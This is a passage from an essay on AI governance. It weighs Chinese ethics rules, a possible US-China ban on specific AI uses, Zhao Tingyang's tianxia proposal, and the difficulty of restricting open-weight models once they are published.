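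Recent Chinese rules take the same approach as Fu. 新民周刊 reports that in 2023 ten government departments issued trial measures for ethics reviews in science and technology, which combine promoting innovation with preventing risk. In 2024, Shanghai published voluntary guidelines for humanoid robots. An ethics review can catch a bad project, and voluntary guidelines can help a well-meaning company, but neither is much use against a company or government that expects to gain from building a prohibited machine.

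If one country alone banned general-purpose systems, its companies would have reason to complain that foreign rivals were getting ahead. China and the United States could more easily agree to prohibit a few acts, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, because neither would have to withdraw a popular product. Such an agreement would also fit He's view that people agree more readily on prohibitions than on what to pursue, but it would leave most general-purpose AI unrestricted.

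Zhao Tingyang's call for a new kind of world politics is more ambitious. Zhao is best known for a theory of tianxia (天下, "all under heaven"), a political order that would include the whole world. Such an order might supply the missing authority above states. But an authority strong enough to overrule both China and the United States would be a dangerous concentration of power, and He Huaihong's warning about what a few warlords can do would apply to whoever controlled it.

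Even if a few leading companies kept the limits without such an authority, their competitors might not. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Developers of these models might slow down if the leading companies stopped, since they can learn from those companies. But if they kept advancing, a company that froze its models at today's level would eventually have open-weight competition at that level. Its restraint would give governments some time to act, but the company could lose customers to competitors.

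Downloadable models also weaken the argument that people should try the safer choice first because they can change their minds later. A company can switch off a closed model that runs on its own computers, but once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, no government can be sure of recovering them all, and users can remove the developer's restrictions. Governments would therefore have to enforce a limit before a model is published. This is more practical than inspecting every user, because relatively few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, but the Chinese and American governments would both have to do it.
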